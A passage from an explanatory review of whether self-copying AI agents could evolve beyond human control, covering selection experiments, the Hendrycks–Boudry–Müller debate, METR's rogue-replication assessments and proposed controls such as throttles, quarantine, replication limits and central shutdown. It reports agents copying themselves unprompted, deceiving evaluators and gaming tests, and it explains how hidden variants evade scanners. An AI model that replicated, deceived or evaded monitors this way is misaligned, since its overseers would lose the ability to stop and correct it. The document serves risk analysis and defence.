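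Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator of this kind to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become a million in about two months. Owners could stop the growth by removing each copy within 4.3 days on average, far longer than they had with Slammer. But few people ever inspect a television box, and copies would have to be removed one at a time because there would be no central server to turn off.

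Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The copies had the same weights, so the improvement came from the notes. Such notes are relevant to evolution because they are a form of heredity and could differ between lines of copies.

### Language models selected for making copies

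None of these tests rewarded an agent for the number of copies it made. They show what agents do when copying helps with a task or when someone requests it, not how a copying objective would change them over many generations. Researchers have published only very small-scale experiments that select language models for copying. Hintze used models with far fewer parameters than any of the agents above, and found that selection for working offspring made copying more accurate, while selection for speed alone ended in extinction.

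In those experiments, each model wrote out a program that trained its successor. Hintze also had models copy their weights directly, which is the method an AI agent would be more likely to use. Small random changes to the weights made the copies differ, and the fittest models were those that did best at a simple block-catching game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. The surviving models' average score rose only from 50% to between 57% and 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because damage to the copying code accumulated faster than selection could remove it.

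Twelve populations at that rate survived by losing the ability to mutate. In each, the same small change disabled the line of code that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact. A model with this change had an advantage because none of its offspring were faulty. Selection favored reliable copying so strongly that it ended these populations' evolution, including any further improvement at the game.

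Hintze got the opposite result for the game in a line of models in which mainly the game-playing part of the program varied. Selection depended only on the game score, as long as the model could still reproduce. The line reached a perfect score after 107 steps, but the resources needed to make a copy doubled because nothing selected for efficient copying. As in the lines that Hintze selected for copying, whatever the score left out got worse.

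Evolving a model that knows as much as a typical AI agent is much harder. Hintze had a language model with 0.6 billion parameters train a successor on text the parent generated. After two or three days on one graphics processor, the successor could reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on general tests it scored only about a third as far above chance as its parent. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 somewhat better copies would take four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

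An agent that copies its own weights file avoids this loss, and the copies are exact, so selection has no differences in the weights to act on. It could still act on anything else the copies inherit and change, such as their instructions, tools or the notes they leave for one another.

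## Expert disagreement over selection among AI systems

Nobody has yet reported AI agents that copy themselves and evolve outside a laboratory, so experts have to predict whether this will happen from the theory of selection, the history of domestic animals and how current models behave in tests. They mostly agree that selection could favor AI systems that harm people, but they disagree about whether the selection acting on today's systems does.

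### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks gave the best-known version of the argument in 2023. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ, because companies and users adapt them for different purposes.
2. New systems keep many traits of older ones, because developers copy what works.
3. Some systems spread more than others, partly because of their traits.
4. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold, and natural selection acts on AI systems.
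5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, and the conditions under which it favors altruism are unlikely to hold between advanced AI systems and people.
6. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish.

A system is "selfish" here if its behavior helps its own information spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Hendrycks includes many cases in which an AI system takes over a person's job. This definition is broad enough that step 6 could be true without any AI system seeking power. But Hendrycks also expects the successful systems to deceive people, gather power and resist shutdown.

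Competition between companies drives the process. Suppose one company tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options, so they do better whenever a profitable violation would go unnoticed. Other companies then copy its approach. Companies also hand more decisions to agents because checking their work costs money. As for step 5, animals mostly evolve altruism towards relatives, or towards others who can repay them. AI systems are not our relatives, and a system that no longer depended on people would have little reason to repay them.

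Steps 1 to 4 establish that selection acts on AI systems, but not how strongly. Hendrycks adds that competition will weaken safety measures until selection matters more than developers' intentions. Most of the later dispute is about this claim.

### Domesticated AI

The main reply came in 2025 from two philosophers, Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* They accept that AI systems may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider those conditions too weak to support a prediction of selfishness. They rely on Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", which locates evolving populations along several dimensions, including how accurately members copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than luck. Darwin's theory explains some populations very well and others only marginally. Boudry and Friederich put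 most computer viruses among the marginal cases because the viruses replicate without varying.

They also argue that AI development differs greatly from typical Darwinian evolution. Engineers make large changes instead of small random ones. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so a system can inherit traits from many lineages at once. The most important difference is that engineers can partly predict what a change will do and choose accordingly.

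Boudry and Friederich compare selection among AI systems to the breeding of domestic animals. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and can favor the docile ones. AI companies likewise want obedient and helpful products, so even ruthless competition need not favor selfish ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, and describes AI systems as more likely to flatter their users than to dominate them. It also attributes cases of psychosis and suicide to chatbots that encouraged people's delusions, which suggests that systems can do serious harm without being domineering.

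The Darwinian dimensions measure how well Darwinian theory fits a population, not how dangerous the population is. For example, bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance between unrelated lines, which makes them less typical of Darwinian evolution but makes their infections harder to treat. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an AI system might do something similar by finding code that helps it replicate and adding it to itself.

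Foresight is a better reason for reassurance, because a breeder who expects a variant to be dangerous can reject it before it does harm. But Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that self-improving AI systems might eventually supply the foresight themselves. Evolution would still be directed, but not necessarily towards anything people want.

Breeders can also get traits they never asked for, as in the simulated market where a charge for text made accuracy collapse. In eight of its ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, and Pilgrim and colleagues found evolved instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". They compare the result to the selfish behavior Hendrycks described, although no agent was pursuing its own interest. The result supports Hendrycks's view that a market can favor traits its customers don't want, but not the prediction that AI systems will seek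 power. Anyone who read the evolved instructions could also have seen the problem.

Formal models have not settled the matter either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats an AI's probability of acting in line with human aims, rather than independently of them, as a heritable trait. The paper states that its model omits selection by the organizations that develop and deploy AI, the factor Boudry and Friederich consider decisive.

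### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning about evolvable AI in *PNAS*. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The terms "breeder scenario" and "ecosystem scenario" come from the *PNAS* article. A breeder scenario is essentially what Boudry and Friederich call domestication.

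Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI agents to meet all the conditions for Darwinian evolution soon. They think this could matter more than whether AI reaches human-level intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. AI systems could also evolve faster than organisms, because they could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design instead of relying on chance mutations.

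In an ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria for success, so anything that produces more copies counts. A replicator that uses another's resources to copy itself has an advantage over one that uses only its own, which is why parasites and cheats kept appearing in Tierra. An AI agent could similarly gain from computing power that somebody else pays for. The institute's summary adds that people and AI systems draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would "sooner or later" take some that people need to survive. That conclusion assumes that nothing else limits the replicator's growth first.

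The article also warns that attempts to control evolving AI will favor whatever escapes control, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of a program's 10,000 copies have a heritable trait that hides them from a scanner, and each scan removes 90% of the visible copies. If no new copies appear, two scans leave 99 visible copies and 100 hidden ones. The hidden share rises from 1% to just over half, while the total population falls by 98%. Imperfect control therefore helps a lot at first, but the defenders need another method before the hidden copies multiply.

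### Whether breeding keeps AI controllable

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that control over copying makes evolvable AI less dangerous, but they doubt that breeders can keep that control. Farmers have bred animals and plants for milk, fur or larger stalks, none of which helps a cow or a corn plant escape. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control other species.

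Boudry answers this in his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a version of which Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. He points out that programmers have been improving chess computers for decades, and that these programs now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance arises only if someone programs it in or it evolves over thousands of generations of blind selection, not from intelligence itself.

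The chess example shows that a program can be highly capable and still controllable, but it is a weak test of the claim about AI agents. A chess program can only choose moves in a game, so however well it plays, it cannot copy itself or mislead the people who run it. AI agents use general tools, and skills that are useful for ordinary work, such as managing servers, are also useful for replication. Breeding can therefore make agents more able to escape even if it gives them no desire to do so.

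Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that no single breeder controls AI, and they consider the situation more like ecology than farming. Anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users may select for traits its developer tried to remove. A platform might favor whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal might favor whatever gets past a filter.

Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with conflicting preferences. An AI system that a criminal adapts for crime still serves a human purpose, so he sees no need to call it selfish. This seems right about where the harm comes from, but it is less reassuring about the size of the harm, since the people who wrote Code Red and Slammer also fully controlled their designs until they released them.

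### The letters of July 2026

Boudry also made his case in a short letter to *PNAS* in July 2026, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but called "overstated" the April article's estimate of how close that threat is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended both the estimate and the case for acting now.

One of their replies is that behavioral tests are poor at finding rare failures. Breeders have to rely on such tests because nobody can yet tell from a complex AI system's weights everything it might do. If a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, for instance, 1,000 tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the failure. If a million people then each used the system once, they would encounter about ten such failures. This problem affects any complex software, but it is more serious when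 the next generation consists of copies of whatever passed.

### What deception shows

The April article cites deception in current models as evidence that breeders cannot tell which systems are safe. Boudry doubts that this behavior is deception. Language models learn from text that people wrote and continue whatever story they are given, so a model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will tend to act like one. A Darwinian explanation would require deceptive systems to outcompete honest ones over many generations because deception helped them spread. At present, he argues, deception hinders a system's spread because companies respond by retraining the model.

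Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it comes from evolution or from training. They argue that the system could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with heritable variation.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Boudry is right that deception in a test is poor evidence that AI systems are already evolving by natural selection, but deception could still weaken human control whatever caused it, as Müller and colleagues argue.

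Boudry's point about retraining also applies only to deception that companies detect. In Ofria's simulation, a test that deleted fast copiers favored programs that copied slowly only during the test. Harris's model is another reason for caution, because in it selection favors deception while humans still control all the computing.

The closest experiment to the one Boudry asks for may be a simulated market for contracts, which Pilgrim and colleagues describe in their review. Agents in this market came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But each agent changed by rewriting its own instructions, whereas a Darwinian explanation requires deceptive agents to leave more copies than honest ones.

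### How near the danger is

Müller and colleagues argue that the danger is near, citing agents that copied themselves without explicit instruction and agents that broke into machines and copied themselves there. They grant that this copying is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it makes a transition to an ecosystem scenario possible.

The evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. At Fudan University, agents copied themselves without an instruction in some trials of one scenario. They describe the copying to vulnerable machines as unauthorized, but Palisade's researchers had told the agents to replicate and had set up the targets. Both studies are evidence that agents can copy themselves, but neither includes a population in which some heritable variants left more copies than others.

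Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also described the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of programming agents that rewrote their own code, as a step towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees because its designers chose the programming tests that largely determined which agents became parents. On the definition both sides use, Boudry is right that this is breeding. The system is still relevant to the dispute because it automated the production of variants, so turning it into an ecosystem would mainly require giving up control over which variants continued.

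They also disagreed about a comparison with Covid-19. The April article warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the whole evolution of AI so far. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that scientists knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and stricter rules could have narrowed those routes. Boudry's objection is a good argument against the idea that AI has already had a long, dangerous evolution, but it doesn't answer the argument for acting in advance.

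Neither side measures how much time is left. Müller and colleagues write that their "intuition" agrees with Hendrycks's, and that this should be alarming. Their agreement is some evidence, since they come from different fields, but they had read Hendrycks's paper and cite it in support, so the estimates are not independent.

### How far precaution should go

Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement on the environment. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that, when some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion.

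The Rio principle covers only cost-effective measures, so applying it requires comparing what a measure costs with how much risk it removes. The rule of preparing for the worst outcome leaves out that comparison, so it does not follow from the Rio principle. It also gives the most pessimistic expert a great deal of influence over policy.

Boudry thinks a ban on self-replicating AI agents is probably justified, and he finds it plausible that some AI system will eventually go feral through an accident or a deliberate release. If that happens, he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with other AI systems helping the defenders. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

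The history of computer worms partly supports this view, since defenders have recovered from every major outbreak so far. But Slammer had infected almost every vulnerable machine before most people knew it existed, so defenders do not always respond in time to limit the spread. The survival of a host species is also little reassurance by itself, because for decades myxoma virus killed most of the rabbits it infected without wiping out the species.

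In practice, the sides may differ most over open-weight models. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete. Such control seems hard to apply to models that anyone can download and copy. Boudry sees the many people who modify these models as breeders, so he has less reason to object to the models.

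### Rogue replication

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat model in 2024 that it calls rogue replication. It later defined this as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. The definition doesn't mention heredity or selection, so a single model that filled thousands of machines with exact copies would qualify.

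Such an agent would have to run somewhere its developer could not switch it off. If it relied on a closed model, it would need to get the weights out of the company, which good security could prevent. An open-weight model has no such barrier. The agent would then need computing power, which it could pay for, steal or obtain by fraud. Banks, cloud companies and the police work to prevent theft and fraud. It would also have to keep its machines running, and the models tested on RepliBench did poorly at setting up copies and holding on to access.

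A large population requires growth as well as survival. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of surviving any given week. A copy that never replicates has about a 5% chance of lasting thirteen weeks. But if each copy also sets up more than 0.2 new ones a week on average, the expected population grows, even though most copies soon disappear. An agent that is unlikely to survive long alone can therefore still found a lasting population. The population is most vulnerable at the beginning, when removing a few copies can end it.

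METR judged in November 2025 that OpenAI's models were unlikely to be capable of rogue replication within six months. The judgment relied on each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes on software tasks. A deliberately aggressive projection for April 2026 was at most 13 hours 25 minutes, and METR considered anything below 20 hours too low for this threat. METR also expected agents to do worse in the real world than in tests, especially when police or fraud investigators were working against them.

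That forecast has expired, and the measure behind it has become harder to use. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The second figure is outside the range in which METR trusts the test. The earlier reassurance depended on a figure of 20 hours, which lies between the two results.

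METR has also studied whether internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it highly robust. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies gave METR unusual access, though they could redact information or withdraw without public notice.

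A rogue deployment doesn't have to leave the company or produce further copies, so this result is not an updated estimate of rogue replication. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* now groups the work under alignment, control and the acceleration of AI research, and no longer has a separate heading for rogue replication.

### One replicator or an evolving population

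Müller et al. and METR worry about different events. A program that replicates can overload networks, as the Slammer worm did, or resist removal without evolving. Evolution requires both replication and heritable differences between copies that affect how many further copies each one leaves.

Evolution also takes time. The faster copier in the earlier arithmetic example needed 44 generations to reach half the population, which is more than four months at three days per generation. Defenders who removed the whole population within a few weeks would leave little time for selection to act. However, a removal method that misses one heritable variant can change the population in a few days, as in the scanner example.

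A successful replicator would be an emergency even if it never evolved. Evolution would make the emergency harder to end, because a method that removed the first copies might fail on their descendants. Removing copies early helps against both dangers, since a smaller population also produces fewer variants.

### What would change each position

Hendrycks predicts that competition will overcome people's preference for safe systems. The prediction would look wrong if, over several generations of products, agents with strict rules kept their market share while agents that bend the rules lost share. A fair test must include tasks where breaking a rule is profitable and hard to detect, because otherwise strict rules would never put a company at a disadvantage.

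The strongest evidence against Boudry and Friederich's view would be a harmful trait that kept spreading after people noticed it and tried to breed it out. A harmful trait that a company or criminal chose would not count, because Boudry and Friederich already accept that breeders can have bad aims. The market experiment doesn't settle the question, because nobody in it tried to restore accuracy while the charge for text remained.

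Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect selection for cognitive ability to erode human control. They would have reason to reconsider if successive generations of more capable agents, with the same tools and opportunities, remained equally easy to correct and shut down. The tests would have to be indistinguishable from ordinary use, since agents that could tell the difference might behave better only when tested.

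Boudry thinks the danger is not close. That view would be hard to maintain if investigators found AI agents on other people's machines that had produced several generations of copies without human direction, and if inherited differences affected which copies lasted. Finding a single self-copying agent would not be enough. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable thresholds that would make such judgments less subjective.

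METR's 2025 assessment would no longer apply to an agent that obtained its own computing power and kept it for weeks while people tried to take it away. Repeated failures to do this by much more capable agents would be evidence against the risk, but only if the agents were trying, because an agent that could replicate but had no reason to would also fail.

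## Proposed controls on replication

Experts who disagree about how soon AI systems might evolve out of control agree on some of the remedies. Even Boudry thinks a ban on self-replicating agents is probably justified. According to the abstract in The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to restrict copying, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change selection pressures so they work against deception. Computer security researchers have worked on related problems since the 1980s, and their controls have the best evidence, though most of it concerns fast worms whose copies were all alike.

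### Rewarding work instead of copies

The simplest control is to avoid scoring programs by how many copies they make. This takes no extra work, but selection still occurs as long as programs can copy themselves and differ in how fast they do it.

A stronger control makes copying depend on verified work. In the earlier arithmetic example, where an honest program grew 1.8-fold each generation and a cheat doubled, a 30% bonus for verified work required a check that caught about 43% of cheats. Suppose the system instead deletes every program that fails the check. If the check passes a cheat with probability p and an honest program with probability h, their growth factors are 2p and 1.8h. The cheat loses ground whenever

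p < 0.9h

Deletion is a harsher penalty than a lost bonus, so a less accurate check is enough when programs that fail are deleted. A check that never fails honest work needs to catch only slightly more than 10% of cheats. If it wrongly fails 20% of honest programs, it has to catch 28%.

Avida and the polynomial experiments of Cicala and colleagues are the best evidence that rewarding verified work can preserve useful functions. A system that copies programs centrally, as in one version of the polynomial experiments, can also check each program's work before copying it.

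The weakness is that p can change, because any heritable trait that helps cheats pass will spread, as it did when Ofria's programs stopped copying themselves while being tested. Harris's proposal to use objective criteria helps most where a computer can check the answer exactly. Any reward rule works only while someone controls which programs get copied, so it can't govern copies that have escaped.

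### Permission to copy

Requiring human approval for each copy limits how fast a population of agents can grow. If one reviewer approves at most 200 copies a day, a single program can become about 6,000 in thirty days. Without that limit, a program that doubled every day would become more than a billion in the same period. The limit holds even if the reviewer misjudges some requests.

Approving copies one by one is impractical for an agent that starts thousands of short-lived helpers, so a person would more likely approve a maximum number for the whole job. Software can also select the actions that a person should review. OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding agent to turn on a feature that flags potentially dangerous actions for the user to review, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. This saves the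 user time, but the user won't be asked to review a dangerous action that the software misses.

The system that runs the agents has to enforce any limit on replication, because an instruction is not enough, as Zhang and colleagues found when they forbade agents to use a cluster's resources. What the limit counts also matters. The faulty worm at Xerox PARC crashed dozens of machines because its target counted only working segments. A limit on the number of machines it could try to use would have stopped it much earlier.

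A computing budget shared among all copies can keep an agent from gaining processor time by copying itself. If every copy receives its own allowance, an agent with 100 hours of processor time can get 500 hours by making four copies. If the five share the original allowance equally, each gets 20 hours and the total stays at 100. An agent might still copy itself to finish sooner.

A fixed budget favors copies that use less of it. If safety checks draw on the agent's own budget, a variant without them can make more copies, so it is better for the system's owner to give the checks a separate budget.

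Rana and Singh propose that developers sign each agent variant they approve, and that machines run only variants with a valid signature that the developer has not withdrawn. This resembles Bontchev's scheme for self-spreading programs, but it also affects evolution. Any altered copy would fail the signature check, so machines that enforced the rule would run a mutant only if a developer had approved it. The rule would not stop variants from running on machines that don't check signatures, which today include most computers that can run an open-weight model.

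Rana and Singh would also release an agent only if it cannot obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. These restrictions target the steps a replicator needs most, but those steps are also useful in ordinary work. Müller and colleagues argue that a trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes breeding AI systems riskier. The trade-off would give a company a reason to loosen such restrictions whenever a competitor does.

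### Records of descent

When investigators find a dangerous variant, they need to know which other systems inherited its fault. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering each agent's instructions, stored memories, tools, and deployment settings. The records would also cover adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behavior), merged models, and the models used to score behavior in training.

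This list is sensibly broad, because recording only the weights would have missed the notes that helped later copies in Zhou and Freeman's experiments. Lineage records also make it possible to apply a rule to a whole line of descent, as Ofria eventually did in Avida.

Rana and Singh want existing risk assessments to include an "evolvability risk assessment", which looks for a complete evolutionary loop in the system around a model. It covers five properties:

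- **Replication:** whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- **Heredity:** whether instructions, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one instance to the next.
- **Variation:** whether the system can rewrite, retrain or merge its parts, or make new tools.
- **Selection:** whether rewards, test scores, user engagement, sales, survival or evasion affect which variants continue.
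- **Access:** whether it can act through browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's procedures.

The agent tests described earlier show why the five belong together. The Shanghai agents could start new instances and had access to a computer cluster, but the tests did not select among inherited changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine had heredity, variation and selection, but its designers controlled which agents became parents. Neither was a complete loop outside human control. A developer who combined their features might create one, even if separate assessments of the parts found nothing alarming.

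Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system, as a reason for urgency. Agents in this system can revise their own instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during a single uninterrupted run, and the system can also update the underlying model. An assessment made before the run could therefore be out of date by the end.

The proposal has not been tried, and it calls for measurable thresholds but lacks the numbers they seem to need. Its release conditions are bans and requirements, such as independent logs of high-risk actions, and it gives no rule for combining the five properties into a decision. Record-keeping also becomes harder when developers merge models. If every model in a lineage came from merging two others, a model could have up to 1,024 ancestors ten generations back, and one developer who kept no records would leave a gap in the history of every descendant.

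### Slowing and blocking the spread

Controls on the network don't require the cooperation of whoever wrote the program. Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* (2002) proposed limiting how fast a computer can connect to new machines. The proposal relies on the fact that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and mostly returns to machines it has used recently.

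*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a throttle built at Hewlett-Packard to limit how quickly a computer could connect to new machines. It let the computer connect freely to the machines it had contacted most recently and queued most other connections, releasing them at a rate of one new machine per second. If the queue grew very long, the throttle blocked all further connections. The throttle stopped the Nimda worm a quarter of a second after infection, when the worm had made one connection. A harmless test worm that made 20 attempts per second took about five seconds to stop and made five connections.

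Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 computers, with ten trials for each setting. Without throttles, the worm reached all 16 in just over 20 minutes. Throttles on a quarter or half of the computers gave almost no protection against infection. With throttles on three-quarters, the worm reached only about half of the computers in the same time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes. When every computer had a throttle, the worm did not spread.

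The traffic results were better at low coverage. Throttles on half of the computers cut the worm's traffic by more than half, which matters because Slammer did most of its damage by filling networks. When a throttle mistakenly acts on a legitimate connection, it usually only delays it. Early trials with users found no noticeable slowdown.

A throttle stops a worm from leaving a machine, not from entering it, so it mainly protects other people. An owner therefore has little selfish reason to install one, and the Nimda trials suggest that throttles must be widely installed to work. Williamson's *IM security virus throttling in scale free networks* presents throttling as a way to slow and contain a virus until more definite measures are ready, not as a cure. Because a throttle responds to unusually fast connections, it is less useful against the small AI models that Zhou and Freeman expect to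 spread over days.

Quarantine blocks traffic from infected machines to healthy ones. In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues simulated how soon it must begin to contain a worm. They compared blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, with content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches a known piece of the worm. They counted a quarantine as fully effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, no more than 1% of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours.

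The simulated worm resembled Code Red. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses per second out of 2³², and 360,000 of those addresses belonged to vulnerable machines. The rate at which one infected machine finds victims at the start is

β = 10 × 360,000/2³²

which is about 0.00084 per second, or one victim every 20 minutes. Blacklisting worked if it took effect within 20 minutes of each infection, because the average machine was then cut off before it infected another. This is the epidemic threshold again. (The simulated worm was somewhat faster than the estimates for the real Code Red given earlier, which is why the deadline is 20 minutes and not 33.)

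Content filtering could begin as late as two hours after the outbreak started. A blacklist must be updated for every new infection, but a filter can block all copies of the worm using a single description. If every copy were different, a filter would need a description of each one and would do no better than a blacklist. An evolving population would therefore shorten the time defenders have to react.

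Faster worms leave much less time to respond. For a worm that made 100 attempts per second, blacklisting had to start within 3 minutes and filtering within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10% of vulnerable machines. At 1,000 attempts per second, filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. People can't respond that quickly; during the real Code Red outbreak, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw the worm used.

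All these deadlines apply only if every machine takes part. When Moore and colleagues had 75% of customer networks filter their traffic two hours after the start, the Code Red-like worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines. When the 40 largest internet providers filtered traffic, infections stayed below 5%, because so much traffic between other networks passes through them. But even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% for a worm ten times as fast, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, and the worm kept spreading along the rest.

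Throttling and quarantine work better together. Moore and colleagues note that universal throttling could slow a worm up to tenfold, although its growth would still be exponential. The blacklisting deadline is inversely proportional to the worm's speed, so a tenfold slowdown would extend it from 20 minutes to more than three hours. For a worm as fast as Slammer, the deadline would increase from about 12 seconds to two minutes, which only an automatic system could meet.

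### A limit on the replication rate

Regulators could limit how much a program replicates, whatever its purpose. Karl Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania proposed this in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2026, with thresholds modeled on R₀, the basic reproduction number of a disease. The software equivalent, R, would be the average number of copies that each copy makes before it stops or someone removes it.

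Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi (2005), in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, applied similar mathematics to worms. They treated an outbreak as a branching process, in which each copy leaves a random number of new ones, and used the model to design an automatic method of stopping worms early. In the standard version of such a process, when R is below 1, the expected total number of copies that ever exist, starting from one, is

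1/(1 − R)

The total is 2 if R is 0.5, 10 if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. A small error in measuring R therefore matters much more near the threshold of 1, so a regulator would want a limit well below it.

R, the average number of copies each program leaves, is hard to judge from a few outbreaks because of chance. Suppose R is 1.1 and the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events. A line that starts from a single copy then has about an 82% chance of dying out by itself. Three such lines would all die out more than half the time, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the program could not sustain itself.

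The value of R also depends on where the program runs. A program that can't sustain itself on a well-run company's network may do so among neglected television boxes, so a single certified figure could mislead. Like R₀, R doesn't measure how fast something spreads. An online service that grows from three copies to twelve during a busy hour would exceed any sensible limit without being dangerous. A workable rule would therefore have to exclude copies that someone has approved and can still stop.

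Ulrich also suggests a public registry of vulnerabilities in self-modifying code, supervised trials of new rules, and "digital biosafety levels", which would require stricter containment for riskier software, as laboratories do for more dangerous germs. Ulrich bases the case for these measures on three imagined scenarios, involving coding agents that modify themselves, companion chatbots that seek resources, and trading programs with legal standing. The scenarios can help in deciding what a rule should cover, but they are not evidence that the rule would work.

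### Detecting self-replicating programs

Blacklists, removal and limits on R all require someone to recognize the program. In the 1980s, Cohen proved that no detector can do this perfectly. The argument in Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, is short:

1. Suppose a detector D can examine any program and always correctly answer whether it is a virus, meaning a program that infects others.
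2. Then someone could write a program P that runs D on P itself. P infects other programs if D answers that P is not a virus, and does nothing if D answers that it is.
3. If D answers "virus", P infects nothing, so D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", P infects other programs, so D is wrong again.
4. D therefore gives a wrong answer about P, which contradicts the assumption. No such detector can exist.

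The proof holds regardless of D's computing power or design. The same reasoning applies to worms and self-copying agents if "copies itself" replaces "infects other programs". *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), the published version of this work, concluded that complete defense against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

The proof rules out a detector that always answers and is never wrong. It does not rule out a detector that recognizes every exact copy of a known virus, one that sometimes answers "unsure", or one that makes few mistakes on the programs people actually use. It also leaves open the option of a machine that runs only programs on an approved list, which blocks every unlisted virus but also a great many harmless programs.

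An imperfect detector can end an outbreak. If it removes a share d of copies before they replicate, the replication rate falls from R to R(1 − d), and the outbreak shrinks if d is greater than 1 − 1/R. For example, if each copy would otherwise make three more, removing 70% of copies before they replicate is enough. However, as in the earlier scanner example, a variant that the detector finds less often has a lower d and may keep spreading.

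False alarms are often the bigger problem. Suppose 100 of a million programs are unauthorized copies, and a scanner finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one harmless program in a thousand. It will produce 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If it deleted everything it flagged, it would do more damage than many viruses. Detectors therefore work best with responses that are easy to reverse, such as a throttle's delay.

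### Central shutdown

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced by OpenAI in November 2026, for stopping agents that depend on the company's own servers. The system connects all the jobs that run a model in OpenAI's research infrastructure, and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. If Control Room fails, the output stops too.

Control Room stops a job by refusing it permission to continue. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the servers check whether a job still has permission to run when it asks for more output. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Because the servers do the check, it works even if a researcher forgot to put a stop function in a program. If the system fails, it refuses permission by default. This default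 applies to all of OpenAI's research jobs with frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking offline the models it offers to the public.

A faster switch helps a great deal if someone decides quickly to use it, since the halt itself is only part of the response time. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got limited access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but stopping the job took about another two and a half hours. In that time, a worm that doubled every 26 minutes, as Code Red did by one estimate, would grow more than fiftyfold. In 35 seconds it would hardly grow, though Slammer would have grown about seventeenfold.

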